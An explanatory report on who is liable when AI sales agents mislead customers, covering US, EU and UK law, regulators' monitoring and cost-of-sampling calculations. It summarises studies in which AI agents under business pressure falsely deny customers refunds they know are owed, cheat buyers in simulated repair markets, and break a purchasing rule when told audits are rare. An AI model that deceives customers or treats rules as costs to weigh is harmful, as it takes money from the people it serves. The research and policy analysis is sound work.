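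Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the complaint did not identify a single published false review. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to correct. He argued that if the possibility of misuse were enough, makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be breaking the law too. In his view, a supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to deceive. His example of a liable supplier was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark, knew that the licensee was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

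In December 2025, with Ferguson in the chair, the FTC cancelled the settlement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that a supplier may be liable in at least three situations:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- It supplies a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use its product to break the law.

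The FTC concluded that its complaint against Rytr fit none of these. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that they were using the reviews to deceive anyone.

The FTC applied the doctrine again within months, in its "Active Listening" case. It charged Cox Media Group (CMG) with misleading its customers, and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, with supplying the misleading material. DLA Piper (2026) believes this was the first such charge since the Rytr reversal. LexBlog reports that CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the two suppliers $25,000 each. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC will probably tolerate selling a tool that someone might misuse, but it will not tolerate supplying deceptive sales pitches and ready-made answers.

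A sales agent is hard to place on either side of that line. A developer that sells a general-purpose model has supplied a tool, as Rytr did. But Rytr's users had to copy a review and post it themselves, which gave them a chance to notice that it was false. A sales agent writes the pitch and delivers it to the buyer, often without anyone reading it first. If the agent invents a shop's refund policy, the false words come from the developer's product, although the developer did not write them and may know nothing about the shop.

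Ferguson's knowledge test would also leave a gap when a developer knows from its own tests that its model often lies under commercial pressure but does not know which deployers will apply that pressure. The FTC would then have to argue that the developer had reason to expect deception from a particular customer, perhaps because of earlier complaints or because the customer had asked for help writing deceptive instructions.

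### The user

Consumers can also use agents. A household's agent might order the wrong heater, or lie to a shop about a rival's price. Busch found little EU guidance on who should bear the resulting losses. He argues that consumer law cannot settle the question alone, since contract law, the AI Act and product liability rules also apply. He distinguishes between an agent that asks for confirmation at every step and one that buys on its own.

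That distinction would be a sensible place to start. A user who saw and approved an order for the wrong heater could have prevented the mistake, although a false description may have misled both the user and the agent. A user who delegated the whole purchase had no such chance, and making that user pay for an error in the agent's software would also weaken the provider's reason to fix it. Busch warns that uncertainty about liability gives consumers little reason to trust agents with decisions and providers little incentive to offer such services.

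### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, section 1714.46).

In California, this would defeat an argument like the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada. But the law does not make anyone automatically liable, and the claimant still has to prove a case. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the general rule in California is that people are responsible for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and how much of the fault lies with someone else. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

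Suppose a heater company's agent promises a discount that does not exist, and a customer sues. The company cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can say that it tested the agent on 5,000 conversations without finding a false discount, and that the developer then changed the model without telling it. A court might accept that explanation, or divide the blame between the company and the developer. The customer may then have to follow a technical dispute between the two to claim a $50 discount.

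### Lost money under the EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. The directive does not cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's, which according to its preamble do not by themselves trigger liability. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes.

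A European traveller who overpaid for a flight because of a false answer would therefore have to rely on contract law, consumer law or national negligence rules. The directive might apply if an agent wrongly told a customer that a heater was safe to use beside a bath and someone suffered an electric shock. The claimant would still have to show that the agent's software was defective. Because the preamble excludes information from what counts as a product, a court would also have to decide whether the answer was a software defect or just bad information. Most false sales claims cause only financial loss, which the directive will not cover.

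### Strict liability or fault

The main alternative to strict liability is a fault standard, under which a deployer would be liable for its agent's false claims only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

Customers would struggle to prove carelessness. They cannot see an agent's instructions, its test results or the warnings that its deployer ignored, and few would hire an expert to examine them for a claim of a few hundred dollars. Strict liability would remove the need for that proof and make deployers pay for the errors that remain after reasonable precautions. If an agent holds 10,000 conversations a day and misleads 0.2% of customers, 20 people a day receive a false answer. If each lost the amount Moffatt received in damages, their losses would total about C$13,000 a day. A careful deployer could ignore that loss under a fault standard, as Polinsky and Shavell's argument implies.

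Deployers could reply that strict liability would make agents less useful. To avoid mistakes about refunds, a cautious company might have its agent send every customer to a 30-page policy instead of answering. An agent that makes mistakes less often than human employees could also expose its deployer to more claims if it serves more people. These drawbacks are real, but they are limited if the deployer has to compensate only for actual losses. A company could also keep the useful answers by using approved templates or checking messages before the agent sends them.

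A fault standard rewards precautions directly, by giving a defence to a deployer that chose its model carefully, tested it and kept checking its answers. Strict liability also rewards precautions, because a deployer does not have to pay for errors it prevents. The fault defence seems fair to a small shop that buys a ready-made agent and cannot inspect the underlying model. But the customer has no say in how the shop manages this risk, while the shop can choose another supplier, buy insurance or negotiate for the developer to cover its losses, although its bargaining power may be small.

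On balance, deployers should be strictly liable for customers' direct losses, because they write the agent's instructions, hold the records and keep the revenue. Any further penalty could depend on fault. These arguments concern how companies would respond to liability, but an experiment has also tested a liability rule on AI traders themselves.

Strict liability is harder to justify for developers. A developer cannot know whether every heater on sale uses 12% less electricity, and if it had to pay for every false product claim, it might withdraw useful general-purpose tools or refuse to supply small firms. Ferguson's warning is persuasive to that extent. But the comparison with pencils fails when a model is given the correct facts and makes false claims anyway, because the developer trained the model and can test for that behaviour before selling it. A pencil maker has no comparable control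 over what people write. It would be reasonable to hold the deployer responsible for giving its agent accurate facts, and to ask whether the developer took care to prevent the model from contradicting them.

### Agents that know what the customer is owed

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* measured that behaviour with KnownLieBench, the set of customer-service tests described earlier. Its 112 cases cover eight areas of customer service, including airline refunds, rental deposits, vehicle recalls and debt collection. In 64 of them, a real law or a retailer's published policy entitles the customer to what they ask for. In the other 48, the company is right to refuse, which tests whether a model can distinguish valid claims from invalid ones.

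To check what a model knows, the researchers show it the policy and the customer's record and ask, with no customer present, what the customer is owed. Only cases that the model answers correctly count towards its lying rate. The researchers then privately give the model a business reason to refuse. In the retail cases, for example, they tell it that card refunds count against its performance and that it should avoid giving one "by any means available", without mentioning lying.

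Across 18 models, the average rate of lying was 24% to 25%. The table shows how widely the rate varied and what happened when the researchers explicitly told the models to deny the customer's right and make up a reason. The ranges cover customers with low, medium and high initial trust in the agent.

| Model | Lied with only a business reason | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
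| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The knowledge check establishes that the model knew what the customer was owed. False statements about fees or deadlines also count as lies here, but the check does not establish that the model knew they were false. In a second count for 15 of the models, the researchers included only conversations in which the agent never told the customer about the option they were owed. This reduced the average from 21.9% to 14.7% but left the ranking of the models broadly the same. A language model graded the conversations and agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. Human reviewers judged that around 9% of the lies it reported were not lies.

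The business instructions were also blunter than a real company's might be. When the researchers instead told the agents to resolve requests accurately and according to policy, none of the 16 models with published results lied more than 2.1% of the time. So for most models, a deployer could prevent most of these lies by not pressing its agent to refuse refunds.

### Victims who never complain

All the simulated customers could look up the policy, yet their detection rate for lies fell from 72% to 32% as their initial trust rose. Those figures come from the 11 models that lied often enough for a useful comparison. The models lied about equally often to trusting and distrustful customers, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% to 58% as trust increased.

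Real people might notice more or fewer lies than these simulated customers. But in most of the test's cases, a lie counts as a success only if the customer fails to notice it and goes without what they are owed. This points to a general problem with complaints, because the people who lose money do not know that they have a claim.

Moffatt was unusual in discovering the chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had promised a discount, and Moffatt learned that the promise was false when trying to collect it. If the chatbot had falsely said that Air Canada offered no bereavement fares, Moffatt might have paid the full price and never learned of the mistake. Customers often discover a false promise when they try to use it, but they may never discover a false refusal, which is also the kind of error that saves the company money.

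Even customers who find out they were misled may not think a claim is worth the trouble. Moffatt paid a C$125 fee to recover C$650.88 and waited more than a year, and many people would have given up.

Compensation alone therefore leaves a false refusal profitable unless every misled customer recovers the money. If a company saves an amount g on each misled customer, and a share q of them win it back, the company keeps g × (1 − q) per customer on average. To remove the profit, each award would have to be at least g/q.

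Suppose an airline's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers a discount worth C$650, and 1% of them sue and win. The airline saves C$650,000 and pays back C$6,500, plus fees and interest. Each of the ten awards would have to be C$65,000 to remove the profit. Because the tribunal limits each claim to C$5,000, at least 13% of the customers would have to win the maximum award to remove it.

Strict liability would make claims easier to win, but it would not help customers who never claim. A regulator could help them by posing as a customer, or by searching the agent's records after the first proven complaint. In a case like Moffatt's, it could then order the company to find everyone who received the same answer and repay them. Software could do much of that search, since the conversations are already in writing.

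### Choosing a model as a matter of care

One way to judge whether a company took reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose a shop owes 100 customers a day a $40 refund each and presses its agent to avoid paying. If the agent uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and behaves as it did with trusting customers in KnownLieBench, it would lie to about 54 of them and succeed with about 25, who would lose a total of $1,000 a day. If a model that almost never lies cost the shop an extra $200 a day, failing to switch would look careless. It would cost even less to stop pressing the agent to refuse refunds, not counting the refunds the shop already owed.

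The most honest models are not always the largest. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, never lied when it had only a business reason to. Newer models are not always safer either, since Gemini 3.5 Flash lied far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company that upgrades its agent's model without retesting the agent could make its customers worse off.

Published results also make it harder for a deployer to claim that it could not have foreseen the lies, and California's law still allows evidence about foreseeability as a defence. But a good score should not be a complete defence. GPT-5.5 told no lies in about 190 conversations in which the customer was owed something, but a model that lied 1.5% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of doing that well. At 10,000 such conversations a day, that rate would mean 150 lies a day. The test also covered only English conversations with simulated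 customers, so a deployer would need to test the model with its own policies and instructions.

Developers can take precautions too, though poorly designed training could do harm. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on conversations in which customers received what they were owed, its lying rate under business pressure fell modestly, from 51% to 40%. Training on conversations that a grader had sorted by whether the agent lied did not clearly change how often the model lied under pressure. But in conversations without business pressure, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 76%, even when the training was meant to favour honesty. A developer that measured only the number of lies would have missed this, so a court assessing whether the developer had been careful should also ask how many customers the lies fooled.

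## An experiment on AI sellers under liability and verification rules

The case for making deployers strictly liable has so far rested on how companies would respond. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) examined how AI traders themselves behave. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 bought and sold under three legal regimes: no rule, a rule that sellers must bill for the treatment they actually gave, and a rule that sellers must solve the buyer's problem.

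### A repair that only the seller understands

Four sellers compete for four buyers in a market that works like car repair. Each buyer has a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The seller can diagnose it perfectly at no cost. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only small problems, while a costly treatment costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the buyer and an unsolved one nothing, but the buyer pays either way. Sellers post a price for each treatment before buyers choose. A buyer who stays away keeps 1.6 points, and a seller without customers earns nothing.

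Sellers can cheat by giving too little treatment (under-treatment), giving more than the buyer needs (over-treatment), or billing for the costly treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging). For example, a seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the costly one overcharges by giving the cheap one and billing 7.

| Sale | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big problem, honest | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 4 |
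| Big problem, under-treated and billed at 7 | 0 − 7 = −7 | 7 − 2 = 5 | −2 |
| Small problem, honest | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 8 |
| Small problem, overcharged | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 8 |
| Small problem, over-treated | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 4 |

Overcharging only moves 4 points from the buyer to the seller, whereas under-treatment turns a useful sale into an overall loss. Under-treatment is also easier to notice, because the buyer still has the problem.

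### Why theory expects both rules to work

With no rule, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and bills for the costly one. Half of all problems go unsolved, so a visit is worth 5 points on average. Staying away is worth 1.6 and prices are whole numbers, so buyers who foresee this will pay at most 3. Competition pushes the price down to 3, and the market produces 12 points per round.

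Erlei and Meub call the billing rule verifiability. The buyer can see which treatment the seller gave but not whether it was the right one, as when a mechanic leaves the replaced parts in the boot. Overcharging is impossible, but a seller will still favour the treatment with the larger markup. Prices of 3 and 7 give both treatments a markup of 1, so the seller has no reason to cheat. Buyers should look for such prices and sellers should offer them, which would raise the market's output to its maximum of 24 points.

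Under liability, a seller has to solve the problem but can still bill small problems as big ones. Buyers expect this and compare only the price of the costly treatment, which competition pushes down to 5. Output is again 24 points, so in theory the two rules perform equally well.

### Six hundred single meetings

Erlei and Meub combined each regime with four versions of the sellers' instructions. One version gave sellers no goal, and the others told them to care only about their own payoff, about fairness between buyer and seller, or about the total payoff of both. They ran 50 markets for each of the 12 combinations, 600 in all, and the agents in each market met only once.

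| Sellers' goal | Buyers who came with no rule | With verifiability | With liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | None | All | All |
| Own payoff | None | None | All |
| Fairness | None | None | All |
| Total payoff | Almost all | All | All |

Sellers had to decide in advance how they would treat every buyer, so their plans are known even for markets where no buyers came. With no rule, sellers with no goal or a selfish one always planned to under-treat big problems and overcharge for small ones. Sellers without a goal charged about 8 for the costly treatment, so buyers would have lost 3 points on average and were sensible to stay away.

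Verifiability did not stop the fraud. Sellers without a goal charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and they planned to give it to buyers with big problems. Every buyer still went to them, for an expected payoff of about 1 point, though staying away would have left each buyer with 1.6. The selfish sellers charged about 5 and 9, which gave both treatments the same markup, in theory a sign of honesty. Buyers were right to avoid them, because most of these sellers also planned to cheat.

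With liability, every buyer took part and under-treatment ended. But sellers with no goal or a selfish one still overcharged when they could, and they charged about 8 for either treatment. Buyers ended up with about 2 points each, compared with the 5 that theory predicted and the 1.6 they would have had by staying away. Most of the gain from trade went to the sellers.

Sellers told to care about fairness or the total payoff rarely cheated under any regime. Those maximising the total payoff charged so little that they lost money, so few businesses would give an agent that goal. All four sellers in each market had the same goal, so the experiment cannot show whether a fair seller would survive against three that cheat.

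### Sixteen rounds of trading

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination. They left out liability because every buyer had already entered the market under that rule, so there is no evidence on whether the high prices under liability would have fallen over time.

With no rule, selfish sellers soon cut the price of the costly treatment to between 4 and 6, and from the fourth round onwards almost all buyers came to a seller. The sellers did not become more honest, however. With or without verifiability, sellers with no goal or a selfish goal under-treated nearly every buyer with a big problem. Buyers responded to low prices and paid little attention to markups, so a seller could attract them without giving up fraud.

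In half of the markets, buyers could recognise sellers they had used before. They could not learn how other buyers had fared, unlike in the marketplace experiment with complaint-based ratings. With no other rule, this kind of reputation seemed to help buyers when sellers had no goal, raising buyers' combined income over the 16 rounds from 103 points to 184. When sellers were selfish, it seemed to hurt buyers, cutting their income from 160 points to 55, less than the 102 they would have had by staying out of the market.

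Most of these differences probably came from a chance imbalance in buyers' problems, not from reputation. The selfish sellers under-treated every big problem in both groups and charged similar prices. The published averages imply that treatment solved about 69% of buyers' problems in the anonymous markets but only 48% in the markets with reputation. Since these sellers gave only the cheap treatment, buyers in the anonymous markets must have had many more small problems, although each kind should have made up about half. This imbalance accounts for nearly all of the income gap and also distorts the income comparisons between verifiability and no rule.

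The fraud rates are better evidence because they include only buyers with the relevant problem. Among sellers without a goal, under-treatment fell from almost 100% to 87% when buyers could recognise the sellers, so reputation may have helped a little.

### How people behaved in the same market

The design comes from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), which reports an experiment with 936 students. That experiment used the same costs and values, except that sellers without customers received 1.6 points. The table compares its competitive markets with those of GPT-5.1 sellers without a goal. All the markets ran for 16 rounds, and buyers could not recognise sellers.

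| | People, no rule | People, verifiability | People, liability | GPT-5.1, no rule | GPT-5.1, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who came | 73% | 88% | 99% | 77% | 98.5% |
| Under-treatment | 73% | 53% | Impossible | Over 99% | 100% |
| Overcharging | 79% | Impossible | 70% | 62% | Impossible |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 5.19 | 5.42 | 4.66 | 2.70 |

Liability also worked far better than verifiability among people. Markets with human traders achieved 92% of the possible gains from trade under liability, 34% under verifiability and 13% with no rule. Under liability, people paid close to the predicted price of 5, whereas GPT-5.1 sellers charged about 8. But the human sellers had 16 rounds to undercut one another, and the AI sellers had only one.

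Human sellers varied more in their honesty than AI sellers. In a version without competition or any rule, 27% of human sellers gave the right treatment in every round. GPT-5.1 sellers with the same instructions were copies of one model and nearly all cheated, so buyers had almost no honest sellers to choose from. An AI seller with any customers also served about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 for a human seller, so a single dishonest AI seller could reach most of the market.

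In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), Erlei had earlier run a version of the experiment in which human buyers and sellers met only once. Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI agents were also much less successful than these people at establishing cooperation.

### A law that nobody could break

The main weakness of both experiments as evidence for law is that sellers could not disobey the liability rule. When a buyer had a big problem, the software removed the cheap treatment from the seller's options. Under-treatment therefore ended because of the design, not because sellers responded to liability. No buyer had to notice the harm, prove it or wait 15 months for a ruling, as Moffatt did with Air Canada, and no seller could run out of money or disappear.

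Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in practice. A court may not be able to tell whether a treatment relieved a patient's pain, and a repair may fail because the customer misused the car. Liability in the experiments is closer to software that blocks a refund message unless the payment records support it. The experiments provide fairly good evidence that buyers return when they can count on a result, but almost none on whether the threat of a lawsuit would produce that result.

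The sellers' instructions may also have encouraged fraud. In the markets without liability, they stated that sellers were not "legally obligated" to solve a buyer's problem, which few real deployers would tell an agent. They also called the traders "Player A" and "Player B" and told the model to act as a participant in an experiment. A model might treat this as a game where cheating is acceptable, but behave better towards a real customer with a broken car.

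The results come from a single model, and other models may behave differently, as they did in the customer-service tests. But a model that never lied in those tests might still cheat here, because a seller in this market can cheat without stating anything false, by choosing the wrong treatment and price.

### Enforcement that can fail

A better test would let AI sellers under-treat buyers even with a liability rule in place. Each victim would then have a limited chance of compensation, several rounds later and for a fee. Some rulings would be wrong, and sellers could leave with the money and return under a new name. A separate agent could play the deployer, paying the compensation and deciding whether to change the seller's instructions. The test could borrow its comparison groups from *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between AI agents that compared no rule, a written ban without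 enforcement, and monitoring with penalties.

No experiment described here combines all of these features, but three cover parts of the problem. In *Monitoring institutions in health care markets*, Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel (2020) had people play doctors and patients in a similar market. The researchers criticised the 2011 design for making under-treatment impossible, and their own design left doctors free to cheat. A doctor caught cheating had to compensate the patient and pay 1 point for the check.

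| Checks | Under-treatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 91% |
| Random, 10% chance | 41% | 84% |
| Random, 35% chance | 16% | 73% |
| Random, 65% chance | 12% | 46% |
| When the patient asks | 9% | 62% |
| When the patient asks, but catching only 80% of cheating | 11% | 53% |

Checks that sometimes failed still prevented most under-treatment if they were frequent enough. A 10% chance of a check, roughly the rate at which the German health insurers' inspection service reviews hospital cases, made no clear difference.

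The payoffs explain why overcharging was harder to stop. A doctor who under-treated saved 4 points but lost 11 if caught (10 in compensation and 1 for the check), so under-treating paid only if the chance of being caught was below 4/11, or 36%. Prices were fixed at 3 and 8, so a doctor who overcharged gained 5 points but lost 6 if caught. Overcharging therefore paid at any chance below 5/6, or 83%. As with wrongly refused discounts, the seller gains as much from overcharging as the buyer loses, so compensation is a weak deterrent.

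Lei and colleagues tested enforcement in a market where the buyers and sellers were AI agents using the older model GPT-4o. In one version, a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a low-quality product could then pay $1 to challenge the claim and win the deposit. Selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earned $6, while an honest high-quality sale earned $4. If p is the chance of a challenge, deception with a deposit earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so an honest sale earns more once p exceeds 25%.

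Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 when sellers could also offer deposits, even though total sales rose. When messages about a price war put pressure on sellers, deceptive sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference too small to mean much with five runs of each version. Unlike a court, the challenge system never made mistakes, and the market already held the deposits. But sellers could avoid the penalty by not offering a deposit, so this was a closer test of escapable liability than Erlei and Meub's.

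Telling AI agents that enforcement is weak can make some of them less likely to comply than not mentioning a penalty at all. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten of the models always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five other models still always complied.

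The fine was no larger than the saving, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless an audit was certain. Some models apparently treated the fine as a price when given the odds of an audit. These agents were buyers and deceived no one, but a sales agent might treat a small chance of having to compensate a customer the same way. A deployer that wants its agent to obey should therefore state the rule as a requirement and leave out how rarely anyone enforces it.

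## Automated monitoring of advertising in Britain

In the experiment with doctors and patients, checks prevented most under-treatment only when they were frequent, and frequent checks are expensive if people make them. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) uses software for most of its monitoring. Its Active Ad Monitoring system scanned 59.6 million online advertisements in 2025, or about 163,000 a day, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*.

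### From 60 million advertisements to 68 rulings

The ASA enforces codes written by a sister body, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP). ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* and the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describe how the monitoring works:

1. The system captures paid advertisements from social media, search engines and websites, as well as influencers' posts.
2. AI models pick out the ones on a chosen topic, such as gambling or cosmetic surgery.
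3. The models flag those that may break a rule.
4. ASA staff review the flagged advertisements.
5. Staff decide whether to act, for example by telling the advertiser to remove one.
6. What they learn goes back into the system.

The system led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, or 23% of all those the ASA published, according to The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*. That is one ruling for every 876,000 advertisements scanned. Advertisers amended or removed 22,383 advertisements that year, but this total covers all of the ASA's work, including its handling of more than 40,000 complaints, so it doesn't show how many changes resulted from the automated monitoring.

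The annual report gives no total for flagged advertisements either. Individual projects give a better idea of how much the software narrows the search.

| Project | Advertisements captured | Likely breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agents' environmental claims | 362,000 | 213 |
| Airlines' environmental claims | About 140,000 | 5 |
| Weight-loss medicines | More than 95,000 | About 900 |
| Alcohol | Nearly 6,000 | 1% to 3% |

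The ASA's *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025) reports that only 319 of the 362,000 advertisements in the travel project made any environmental claim. One person could read that many in a day or two. Two-thirds of the 319 probably broke the rules, often with vague or absolute terms such as "eco-friendly".

These counts leave out breaches the software failed to flag. They also depend on which topics staff choose to monitor, so a false claim on any other subject could run until someone complains.

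### Weight-loss advertisements before and after

The best evidence that monitoring changes what advertisers do comes from a campaign on weight-loss injections, which firms may not advertise to the public because they are prescription-only medicines. Pharmacy Business reports that from February 2025 to January 2026 the system captured advertisements from 44 pharmacies and online clinics, which placed most of the sector's advertising. The likely breaches included naming a medicine, hinting at one and showing a branded injection pen.

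When monitoring began, 7% of the advertisements probably broke the rules. The ASA reports that this share fell to 4% after a first enforcement notice in April and to 1% after a second in September. CAP contacted 46 advertisers, and all but one gave assurances. According to the ASA's *CAP Enforcement Report Weight loss POMs*, the share stayed at 1% even as the number of advertisements grew.

The campaign had no comparison group, so other causes may explain part of the fall. The ASA worked with the regulators of medicines and pharmacies, and pharmacies have more reason than most shops to worry about regulatory action. Some advertisers may also have switched to wording the software did not recognise. Pharmacy Business reports that 56% of people use terms such as "skinny jab", which a filter built around medical language could miss.

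This rule was also fairly easy to automate, because the breach is visible in the advertisement itself. Software can recognise an injection pen in a picture, but to check whether a heater "uses 12% less electricity", the ASA has to ask the advertiser for evidence.

The results for airlines look even better but are weaker evidence that the ASA's rulings reduced breaches. *Clearing the air*, an ASA report, says that after the ASA ruled against five airline advertisements in 2023, it found only five more breaches, all from one advertiser. The report gives no rate for the period before the rulings, so such claims by airlines may already have been rare.

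### Who can punish an advertiser

The ASA, which the advertising industry created and funds, cannot fine anyone. It relies on publicity, cooperation from online platforms, and regulators with legal powers. Most advertisers comply, but some do not. After the ASA upheld three complaints about airline advertisements in one week, the law firm CMS suggested in *Environmental claims continue to be a key focus area for the ASA* that some major companies might rather risk an adverse ruling than get their green claims right.

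The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has much stronger powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine firms for breaking consumer law without going to court, up to a maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. The £300,000 limit matters for AI agents because a one-person shop with tiny revenue could use one to mislead thousands of people.

The CMA imposed its first such fine on 15 April 2026. Two driving schools owned by the AA, a motoring company, had left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of the prices they first showed to learners. The CMA fined the AA £4.2 million, reduced from £7 million because the company admitted the breach and settled early. The AA also had to refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 customers, who did not need to apply. Such an order compensates victims who never complain, unlike the ruling on the Air Canada chatbot's mistake,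 which compensated only Jake Moffatt.

The fine and refunds together came to about 6.5 times the refunds alone. If the booking fees were the AA's only gain, hiding them would have been unprofitable for any firm that expected at least a 15% chance of being caught. That threshold would be higher if the low initial prices also attracted extra customers.

Other fines followed, including one of nearly £900,000 for the ticket site StubHub (Young, 2026, *StubHub stung for nearly £900k as the CMA cracks down*). By October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations, settled seven, imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). In November the CMA (2026) provisionally found that another ticket site, viagogo, had also hidden fees.

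All seven settled cases concerned online pricing. An investigation into Microsoft, opened in July, concerns what the company told subscribers about changes that included its Copilot AI features, not statements generated by Copilot. The CMA has therefore yet to show how it would prove and punish false statements by a selling agent.

The CMA's first case was quick compared with the American cases, but slow for an agent that writes 10,000 messages a day. The AA's conduct began in April 2025, the CMA opened its investigation in November, and the fine came a year after the conduct began.

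### What British regulators say about agents

On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for consumers. The four work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers the regulators' current work, their plans to cooperate and how existing law applies to these agents.

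They followed it on 16 November with a letter to ministers about what they expect of firms launching such products (DRCF (2026)). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that firms had not consistently approached them early or openly. Eight days after the letter, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in Britain. Meta had made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA, which also warned suppliers against terms that surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong (CMA (2026)).

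The CMA's March 2026 guidance is still the main document on selling agents. Under it, a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee. The CMA warns that an agent can mislead customers through what it leaves out as well as what it says. The agent must answer accurately about prices, products and customers' rights. A business that buys an agent without checking whether the supplier trained it to follow consumer law may itself break the law. When an agent makes mistakes, the business must correct it quickly, especially if the agent talks to many people.

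This settles who is responsible more clearly than American law does. But the CMA can act only on false statements it finds out about.

### Conversations the system cannot see

The ASA applies its codes to advertisements made with AI and to those placed inside AI products, but its monitoring system collects only public advertising. If the heater company's agent promises one customer a 30% saving in a private chat, there is no public advertisement for the system to collect.

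Even with access to the chats, inspectors would need software to compare the claims in them with the seller's records, or would have to settle for a sample. An agent that holds 10,000 conversations a day produces 3.65 million a year, so about 16 such agents would match everything the system scanned in 2025. Filtering by topic would help much less than it did with travel advertisements, fewer than one in a thousand of which made an environmental claim, because nearly every sales conversation contains a factual claim about a price, a product or a delivery.

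### How many conversations to sample

Suppose an agent tells a falsehood in a share q of its conversations. If inspectors choose n conversations at random, the chance that none contains a falsehood is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of catching at least one, they need this chance to be no more than 5%:

**n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)**

For small q, this is roughly 3/q.

| Conversations with a falsehood | Sample needed | Reading time at one minute each |
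|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 499 hours |

If a falsehood is told in 1 in 1,000 conversations, inspectors therefore need to read about 3,000 conversations. The number is nearly the same whether the agent holds 100,000 conversations or 100 million, so sampling is much more practical than reading everything. But the calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every falsehood. If they notice only half, they need to read almost 6,000.

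Inspectors can find false claims by reading far fewer conversations if they know where to look. Suppose 1% of customers mention a child's asthma, and the agent makes a false health claim to a tenth of them. Only 1 in 1,000 of all conversations would contain the false claim, but inspectors who read only those about asthma would need 29 to have about a 95% chance of finding one. The ASA's alcohol project found a similar concentration. About 96% of all the advertisements appeared to follow the rules, but 48% of those for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, and many of these did not state the alcohol content clearly.

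### Mandatory logs

The most direct way to give inspectors these conversations is to require deployers to keep them. The CMA can already demand information during an investigation, and it penalised Euro Car Parks for failing to answer a request, according to Foot Anstey's *From a slap on the wrist to multi‑million pound penalty*. In its guidance on agents, the CMA tells businesses to review conversations regularly but doesn't tell them to keep every one. If deployers had a duty to keep them all, regulators could rely on having the audit trails that the FTC's chair praised.

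Storage would cost little. If a text conversation takes up 10 kilobytes, 10,000 a day would fill about 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Screening all 3.65 million conversations could cost only about $1,300 a year, even at ten times the price of the software check on claims about rivals. Most of the expense would come from people reviewing what the software flagged and from keeping the records secure.

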